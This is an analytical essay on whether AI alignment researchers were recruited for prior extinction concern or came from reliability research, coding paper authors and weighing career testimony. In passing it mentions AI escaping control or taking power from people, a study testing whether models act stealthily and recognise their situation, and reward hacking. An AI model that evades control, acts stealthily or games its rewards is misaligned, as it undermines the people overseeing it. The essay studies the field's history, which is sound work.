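Krueger interned with DeepMind's safety researchers in 2018 but made his career in universities. He became a professor at Cambridge in 2021 and returned to Montreal in 2024. In 2023 he was also a research director on the founding team of the British government's AI safety body, now the AI Security Institute. Krueger told Canadian MPs that he initiated a public statement that year saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio both signed it, though Bengio had once played down the danger.

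These posts could reflect either concern about extinction or ordinary academic success, because professors often advise governments. But since leaving the institute, Krueger has turned against the kind of work it does, calling many of its methods "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. His objection, as he explained to the MPs, is that a test can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He did not expect any amount of investment to change this soon, and he thought superintelligence might be only about five years away.

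In late 2025 he announced a new nonprofit, Evitable, in *AI is not inevitable*. It aims to persuade the public to stop the race to superintelligence, which he suggests doing by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks that even without certainty that AI will escape control, people should not take a large risk if there is a tolerable way to avoid it. He compares the plan to limits on nuclear weapons, and thinks it could attract more political support because nobody has built superintelligence yet.

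Evitable's appeal for donations explains why he didn't just carry on with research. It argues that most work on AI safety would probably not be enough if alignment is hard, or if AI causes a catastrophe in some other way, such as by gradually taking power away from people. The appeal also lists ways the project could do harm, such as turning AI into a partisan issue or damaging the reputation of AI safety researchers.

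Someone who wants to prevent extinction will usually work on alignment, and so will someone who finds the problem fascinating, so the work alone rarely shows which motive a person has. The two would choose differently only if the first decided that the research was unlikely to succeed in time. Krueger decided that and turned to campaigning, which an interest in machine learning or alignment would not explain. Christiano's return to theory is much weaker evidence of which motive he had.

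Krueger made some sacrifice, since he paid for Evitable himself at first. But he had a position to fall back on, as Mila, the Montreal AI institute, lists him as a core member and an assistant professor at the university. He wrote in 2026 that he was working full-time on Evitable. By then he could also expect a better reception than he had met as a student. A founder of a public campaign may want attention as well as safety, but Krueger's emails from 2015 make it hard to believe that he wanted only attention.

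### Ngo, Irving and the limits of late evidence

Richard Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and worked as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. He left to begin a doctorate on the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, then joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on forecasting and governance. Each move took him further from training models, which would be odd if he were looking for the best machine learning job.

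Ngo resigned in November 2024 and published his farewell message to colleagues. He wrote that the events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. During that time the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, and the company had broken up Leike's team. Ngo also wanted to discuss his ideas more publicly and with more people. He planned to do independent research on governance and the theory of alignment, and was still publishing essays on both in 2025. He left a leading lab without joining another employer when labs were competing fiercely for staff, which is good evidence that he did not value the job most. But he gave two reasons for leaving, and the wish for intellectual freedom would have been enough by itself to explain his decision.

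Irving's later career suggests even more strongly that he was driven by concern. After OpenAI and DeepMind, he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, then started Resolution, a nonprofit that pursues neglected ideas in alignment. In an interview recorded in June 2026, Tom Reed reports that Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Irving thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

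Yet his move to Resolution doesn't show that he is a retrained researcher. His reasons for joining OpenAI around 2017 are not on record. He may have arrived worried about AI, or become worried over the next nine years through his work on debate and language models, and the move would be equally likely in either case.

### The people who stayed

Victoria Krakovna was still at DeepMind when she co-wrote a 2025 paper on testing whether models can act stealthily and recognise the situation they are in. Everitt and Orseau also stayed until at least 2024. Their staying should hardly change anyone's opinion of their motives, by the calculation above. DeepMind had a safety team from early on and let them work on the same problems, so a worried researcher had less reason to leave it than to leave OpenAI. It was also prestigious, which gave people who simply liked the research a reason to stay. The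 evidence of Krakovna's concern dates from before she was hired and would be just as strong if she had left after a year.

Staying at a lab reveals little about how concerned someone is, as events at Anthropic in September 2026 show. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who led the company's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. The two agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a worried person could do more good inside the company or outside it.

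### Money and public explanations

Pay complicates all of these comparisons. When salaries and share prices rise, people give up more money by leaving a lab, so leaving for a nonprofit is stronger evidence of conviction. But people who are already rich from their shares can follow their convictions, or their curiosity, with little financial sacrifice. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 (Zvi, 2026, *AI #195*). If many of its researchers leave for charities and independent research once they can sell their shares, it will be hard to tell whether alignment had been their aim all along.

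The reasons people give in public are also selective. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he wrote at length about the dangers of working at an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). He disclosed that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Few people mention such a step, and many say nothing when they leave. Christiano would not speak for the colleagues who left OpenAI when he did. Researchers who resign over safety often want the public to know, while those who change labs for a higher salary have little reason to announce it, so a collection of resignation letters will make principled exits look more common than they are.

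## Weighing recruitment against convergence

People who give interviews about how they came to alignment tend to have interesting stories. Leike, Christiano, Krueger and Ziegler all learned deep learning after training in something else, and interviewers asked them about it. Someone who took a master's degree in machine learning, applied to DeepMind and got the job has less to tell an interviewer. To choose between the recruitment and convergence accounts, we need predictions that could turn out wrong and a group of researchers who weren't selected for their unusual careers.

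### What each account predicts

If the labs recruited people who were worried about existential risk, most alignment researchers would probably have had that worry before they began alignment work, and many before they learned deep learning. They would probably have preferred employers that openly aimed to build AGI. Their first research topics, such as how to specify an objective or how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor, would probably have come from the literature on existential risk.

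If alignment research grew out of reliability research, alignment researchers would first have worked on adversarial images, the verification of neural networks or safe exploration, and become concerned about extinction later. Many would already have had jobs in machine learning and moved to alignment by changing teams or subjects.

A third possibility, coexistence, is that deep learning's success drew both groups into the same labs without either absorbing the other. Once the best agents were neural networks trained on expensive hardware, people who feared AGI and people who wanted to verify neural networks both had good reason to work at DeepMind. Both orders would then occur among the staff, but in different people, and each group would keep its own teams and problems.

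| | Recruitment | Convergence | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | Concern about existential risk | Reliability research | Either, depending on the person |
| Employer | A lab that aims at AGI | Any strong machine learning group, then an alignment team | The same labs, in separate teams |
| First topic | Objectives and oversight | Robustness, verification, safe exploration | Each group keeps its own |

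A researcher's first topic is the least useful of these tests, because worried researchers sometimes chose reliability topics on purpose. *Concrete Problems* covered five: side effects, reward hacking, oversight of tasks that are costly to check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one speaker, apparently Chris Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to list problems people would accept as reasonable, many already in the literature, and to find credible co-authors at several institutions. The speaker had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He now thinks the paper chose the wrong problems but worked well for building consensus.

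So the last two problems on the list show what the authors thought their colleagues would tolerate, not that the authors came from reliability research. This suggests that Google Brain had plenty of people who cared about dependable systems and had no interest in extinction risk.

The choice of employer is not a much better test, since people join leading labs for many reasons. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, said in the same conversation that he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Whether a person's concern came before their training separates the accounts best, but is also the hardest thing to find out.

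### The colleagues nobody interviewed

Two labs could each have ten alignment researchers who retrained because they feared extinction, all of whom have given interviews. If the first lab's alignment team has 15 members and the second's has 100, retrained researchers make up 67% of one team and 10% of the other. A reader who has only the interviews can't see this difference. Finding more such careers doesn't help either, because the reader still needs to know how many of their colleagues took an ordinary route.

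Famous deep learning researchers who came to worry about AI risk would mislead as examples in the same way. Hinton and Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but this isn't evidence that the labs' alignment teams consisted of deep learning veterans who had changed their minds.

Author lists are a fairer sample because they include people no journalist has interviewed. The 2017 paper on human preferences and the 2018 paper on reward modelling had six authors each. Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg worked on both, so the two papers had nine authors in total.

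### Every author of two papers

In the codes below, "prior concern" means there is evidence that the person took existential risk from AI seriously before starting alignment research at DeepMind or OpenAI.

| Author | Paper | Prior concern | Earlier training | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2017 | Yes: a funder's record from 2015 | Mathematics, theoretical computer science | Retrained |
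| Leike | Both | Yes: 2016 thesis | Software verification, universal AI theory | Retrained |
| Brown | 2017 | Uncertain: later testimony only | Software engineering at startups | Retrained, motive uncertain |
| Martic | Both | Unknown | Machine learning, data science | Apparently an ordinary machine learning career |
| Legg | Both | Yes: 2011 interview | Software engineering, universal AI theory | Co-founded the lab |
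| Amodei | 2017 | Uncertain: profiles and a 2017 interview | Physics, neuroscience, speech recognition | From machine learning to safety |
| Krueger | 2018 | Yes: 2015 email | Mathematics, then deep learning | Retrained at a university |
| Everitt | 2018 | Uncertain: early safety papers, motive unclear | Universal AI theory | Stayed a theorist |
| Vishal Maini | 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

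The lower figure in each range below counts only the clear cases, and the higher one adds everyone who might qualify.

| | 2017 paper (6 authors) | 2018 paper (6 authors) | Both papers (9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior concern | 3–6 | 3–6 | 4–9 |
| Retrained because of that concern | 2–4 | 2–4 | 3–6 |
| Reliability research in machine learning first, concern later | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–3 |

Even if every doubtful case supported it, the convergence account would explain only three of the nine authors. The recruitment account has four clear cases and needs only one of the five doubtful ones for a majority. This favors recruitment, but "retrained" is a narrower category that excludes Legg, who was already working on AI, and Everitt, who did not switch to deep learning. Only a third of the authors clearly retrained, and Krueger's inclusion among them rests on his own recollection, because his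 email dates from after he had started studying deep learning.

Legg is also an awkward case because nobody recruited him. He helped found DeepMind and chose many of the people who worked there. Without him, three to eight of the remaining eight people would count as having prior concern, and two of the doubtful cases would have to support recruitment to give it a majority.

Amodei fits the convergence account better than anyone else on the lists. Big Technology's *The making of Dario Amodei* reports that he joined Baidu in November 2014, when the team thought of him as a biologist, and became interested in safety later, at Google. Bloomberg Businessweek also dates his thinking about the ethics of AI to his time at Google Brain. But it reports that he first became interested in AI in college, after reading a Ray Kurzweil book that predicted human-level AI by 2029, and that at OpenAI he socialized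 in circles connected with effective altruism. He could have begun worrying about extinction before he worked in machine learning, or only while writing *Concrete Problems*. His earlier research was also on speech recognition, not reliability as such, although the failures he saw there troubled him.

Martic may be the most typical person in the table, and he fits neither account. The unsigned profile *Miljan Martic* on me.sh, which is weak evidence, lists a master's degree in machine learning from University College London, several jobs in data science, and then DeepMind. It mentions neither extinction nor reliability. Such profiles rarely cover a person's beliefs, so he may have been worried all along, or he may have been a good engineer who liked the work. If the alignment teams had many members of the latter kind, both accounts would be wrong about most of the staff.

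Maini is even harder to classify. In 2019 the Future of Life Institute thanked him for help with its questions for Leike, which shows that he was interested in alignment a year after the paper, but not whether he was interested before it.

### How far nine people can be trusted

The two papers are not a random sample of the labs' alignment research. They share three authors, so the second adds less evidence than a paper by different people would. Both are also about learning an objective from people, which is where worried researchers should be found if the recruitment account is right. A table based on a DeepMind paper about verifying neural networks would probably look very different, though its researchers might not have called their subject alignment.

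The result may not hold for later years either. Leike's list of publications gives 20 authors for the 2022 InstructGPT paper. Only he and Christiano had also worked on the 2017 paper, so their share of the authors fell from a third to a tenth. Some of the other 18, perhaps most, were also concerned about existential risk. But as the work grew closer to a product it needed more people, and a lab that needs many people quickly can't be as selective about their beliefs as one hiring its first few safety researchers.

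Author lists also give the person who proposed a project the same weight as one who joined for the final experiments, and they may omit someone who built the website for collecting human judgements. If worried researchers set the direction and other people did much of the engineering, recruitment could explain what the teams studied better than it explains who was on them.

### A worked example of mixed evidence

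Some careers contain evidence for both accounts. Suppose a researcher wrote about existential risk early on and also had a background in verification. The percentages here are invented to show how the two facts combine:

```
                            recruited   converged   ratio
early stated concern           60%         15%       4
verification background        20%         40%       ½

both together:   4 × ½  =  2
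```

Early concern is four times as common among people who came by recruitment, so it favours recruitment by 4 to 1. A verification background is twice as common among those who came by convergence, so it favours convergence by 2 to 1. Together they favour recruitment by 2 to 1. If the two routes seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that this person came by recruitment is two in three.

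Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two facts are independent within each group, and they may not be. People who are used to proving that programs work might notice sooner than others that nobody can do this for an advanced AI. If 30% of the converged researchers with a verification background had stated an early concern, instead of 15%, and the figure for the recruited ones stayed at 60%, the first ratio would fall from 4 to 2 and the evidence would balance exactly.

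The answer also applies to only one person. Even if the odds favored recruitment 2 to 1 for each of ten podcast guests, that would not show that recruitment better explains a whole lab, because the guests were invited for their unusual careers.

### Verification before alignment

Leike and Ziegler are examples of this mixture, since both had worked on software verification. Verification is a way of making systems dependable, so a supporter of convergence could cite them both as evidence.

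The claim is weak, because neither of them was verifying a machine learning system. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that his undergraduate research "really had nothing to do with machine learning" and that the change was a big leap. Neither man said that verification had led him to worry about AI. Leike said he had been reading online, and Ziegler credited effective altruism. Even if Leike is counted as a case of convergence, the number of cases rises only from 0–3 to 1–4 of the nine authors, still short of a majority.

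Verification may have influenced how they thought about the problem, which is harder to detect. Ziegler divided safety into giving a system the right objective and training it to pursue that objective robustly. The second part covered much of reliability research, including adversarial examples and safe exploration. He said that OpenAI's safety team was interested in all of this but had so far concentrated more on the objective. Someone with his views could have joined a robustness team without changing them, so his choice to work on the objective is modest evidence for recruitment.

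### Catherine Olsson as a mixed case

Olsson's career fits neither account. In the recruitment account, people become concerned about AI before joining a lab, and in the convergence account, they do reliability research before becoming concerned. Olsson joined OpenAI partly for ordinary career reasons, became more worried about AI while there, and only then moved into reliability research, on Ian Goodfellow's team at Google Brain, which studied adversarial machine learning.

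Her explanation of the work shows why a job title is weak evidence of a researcher's motives. She told Wiblin and Harris that nobody was likely to attack a real system by slightly changing every pixel of an image. She valued the problem because it showed that classifiers do not learn the concepts people hope they will. If powerful systems resembled these classifiers, she thought, researchers would have to correct such faults first. A teammate could have published the same papers just because adversarial images had become a productive subject, with agreed methods and many open questions.

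Olsson also objected to treating "AI safety" as one field. She described it as a community of people who like to use the phrase for their work, which ranged from theorems about decisions to experiments with human feedback. She said Google Brain had very little AI safety work by that definition. Google had a good deal if the term covered any work that gives people more control over what AI systems do, including research on interpretability (understanding what a network has learned), privacy and fairness.

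A head count of alignment researchers depends on how the counter defines alignment. Counting people who call their work alignment will favour the recruitment explanation, because the label was common among people who worried about the long term. Counting everyone who works on the same problems will add many reliability researchers, including some who would not describe their work that way.

### Separate teams in one lab

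DeepMind's organisation in 2019 is evidence for coexistence. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that people across the company were working on robustness to hostile inputs, fairness, verification of neural networks and interpretability. He described these efforts separately from his own technical AGI safety team. Its three parts studied agents' incentives, analysed how existing agents made decisions, and worked on alignment. DeepMind also had an ethics research team and a policy team.

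Leike called this a portfolio and said nobody knew which approach would succeed. Managers might have separated the teams for that reason alone, even if everyone in them had the same motives. The analysis group also looked inside neural networks, so its work overlapped with the interpretability research elsewhere in the company. An organisation chart can't show whether people on different teams talked informally and changed each other's beliefs.

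Transfers from the robustness and verification teams to the alignment team would be better evidence that alignment grew out of reliability research. None of the nine authors is known to have come that way, though Martic and Maini might have. Olah moved in 2018 from Google Brain, where he worked on interpretability, to OpenAI. But he had already co-written *Concrete Problems*, and he told Anthropic's other founders that he had first met Amodei when he was 19. His move looks more like joining old friends than like reliability research turning into alignment.

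Coexistence can explain why there were two kinds of team, but it doesn't explain who was on the alignment team. It is compatible with recruitment for that team and ordinary hiring in the rest of the lab. For DeepMind around 2019, that combination fits the evidence better than either recruitment or convergence alone.

### Memories and later success

Several of the codes rest on what people said years afterwards, which is a difficulty in Tom Brown's case because his stated motive differs between accounts. In an undated post for South Park Commons, Brown wrote only that he had wanted to help with AI research. In August 2025, on the Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), he described a larger motive. According to InfoCaptor's automatic transcript of the episode, he had thought that people might build transformative AI within his lifetime and that nothing would matter more. He had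 considered working at DeepMind, Google Brain and MIRI. Friends told him that worrying about AI safety was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In the conversation among Anthropic's founders, one speaker recalled telling his advisers in 2016 that he wanted to "help out with AI safety" but was not great at mathematics. The transcript does not name him, but he is almost certainly Brown, because he also mentions his startups, six months of indecision and a message to OpenAI, all of which Brown mentions in his own interview.

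One reading is that Brown remembers the motive as stronger than it was. He had by then helped found a company that presents safety as its purpose, and people tend to remember their past selves as more like their present ones. His memory for dates is certainly imperfect, since he said in the 2025 interview that he left his previous company in June 2014 and joined OpenAI about a year later, but OpenAI did not exist until December 2015.

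The other reading is that the early post left the motive out. The post also announced a series of talks by industry researchers, who might have been put off by talk of transformative AI. Some details in his later account, such as having looked at MIRI and being told he would have to be very good at decision theory, would also be unnecessary if he were inventing a nobler motive. On balance, he probably did have some concern about safety before he joined. That is less than a fear of extinction, so he is still coded as uncertain.

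OpenAI's reason for hiring Brown was different again. Greg Brockman told him that few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems (programs that run across many computers). Brown did no machine learning there for his first nine months. A lab hiring for such skills can end up with an employee who is worried about AI without having looked for one.

Krueger's story has changed less. He told Canadian MPs in 2026 that he was already concerned about extinction when he discovered deep learning in 2012. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile from his time as a professor at Cambridge, he had said that he got into AI because of its effects on society, and "x-risk in particular", so he did not invent the motive for Parliament. But he only started at Cambridge in 2021, so both statements came at least nine years after the event, and he could have been repeating a mistaken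 memory.

Amodei has also given different motives on different occasions. He told Wiblin in 2017 that he had moved into AI to understand intelligence. In 2025 he told Big Technology that biology had seemed too complex for human researchers and that AI looked like the only technology that could help. The profile connects this to the death of his father from an illness that soon became curable. Both motives could be true. At least one published profile is wrong about when his father died, since Big Technology puts the death in Amodei's early twenties and Bloomberg Businessweek says he was a teenager.

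Late testimony should therefore count for less than a document from the time. Suppose 60% of recruited researchers would later describe an early concern, and 40% of converged ones would too, because they have since come to share it. The ratio is then 1.5 instead of 4. Multiplying it by the ½ for a verification background gives 0.75, which favours convergence by 4 to 3. If the concern appeared in a 2016 thesis instead of a 2025 podcast, the same career would give 4 × ½, or 2, which favours recruitment by 2 to 1.

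Early documents are also incomplete, because they leave out anyone who kept quiet about a taboo subject. This is another reason to give ranges.

### What published histories add

The best-known study on the recruitment side is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and argue that its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

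They describe a path of recruitment into technology companies, but the imaginary student who follows it already studies computer science and never has to retrain. The path also belongs to a later period. By 2022 there were student groups, careers advisers and large grants, including money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and hardly any of this existed when Krueger went to Montreal. They explain well how a community can supply a lab with worried staff, but they do not give the share of staff who came from that community.

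*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights another of Ahmed and colleagues' observations, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. This could strengthen recruitment, since a lab that hires people its staff already trust will tend to hire from the same circles. *Epistemic Norms* proposes making the community less closed by requiring researchers to publish their methods and results for others to check.

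*Whose Safety?* (2026), which is about anti-Blackness in AI safety, gives a more hostile history. It follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that the movement's ideas descend from a second wave of eugenics, by way of transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related ideologies. Whether or not they are right, an idea's origins can't show when someone came to believe it. *Whose Safety?* also treats researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance as a single community committed to reducing catastrophic risk. If that commitment is part of the definition, an engineer like Martic counts as a believer without any evidence of his views.

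*Whose Safety?* objects that companies, without democratic consultation, wrote the frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and that these frameworks leave out harms to Black people. If the labs chose staff who already worried about extinction, the labs' attention to catastrophe may partly reflect whom they hired, and people with other worries would have had less influence on the rules.

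Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review offers evidence for convergence. They started with 2,783 papers and kept 383. The most common risk in those papers was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour by the system itself, as one would expect of a field rooted in engineering. But their examples of influential work include the use of human feedback to make language models follow instructions, the subject of the InstructGPT paper that Christiano and Leike co-wrote. They also include corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that accepts correction, which MIRI did much to develop. The review counts both as extensions of older safety engineering, although people who feared AI's long-term effects were behind them, so sorting research by subject can hide recruitment that did happen.

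They also dropped papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI. This was a sensible way to define the sample, but the reasons researchers give in a paper are the ones reviewers will accept. *Concrete Problems* has already shown how far these stated reasons can differ from the reasons for writing a paper.

Other histories weaken the contrast between the two sides. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machines that dominate people to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. An engineer could have picked up the worry from Wiener's field decades before Bostrom wrote about it. *Studying People to Study AI* describes nearly the reverse of convergence. In its account, AI safety became a formal field in the mid-2010s with alignment as its first concern, and took in more of system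 safety only after critics said it was neglecting AI's effects on society. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* likewise treats alignment, interpretability and methods for controlling AI as later products of the agenda in *Concrete Problems*. That may be true of alignment, but Olah was already studying what networks learn when he helped write *Concrete Problems*.

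These histories all describe ideas, communities or publications. A study of the people who do the work would come closer to answering the question. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has described research in progress by Ahmed and several colleagues on how alignment researchers work. Separating recruitment from convergence would require asking whole teams, including the engineers, when they first worried about extinction and what they were working on at the time, and checking their answers against anything they wrote then.
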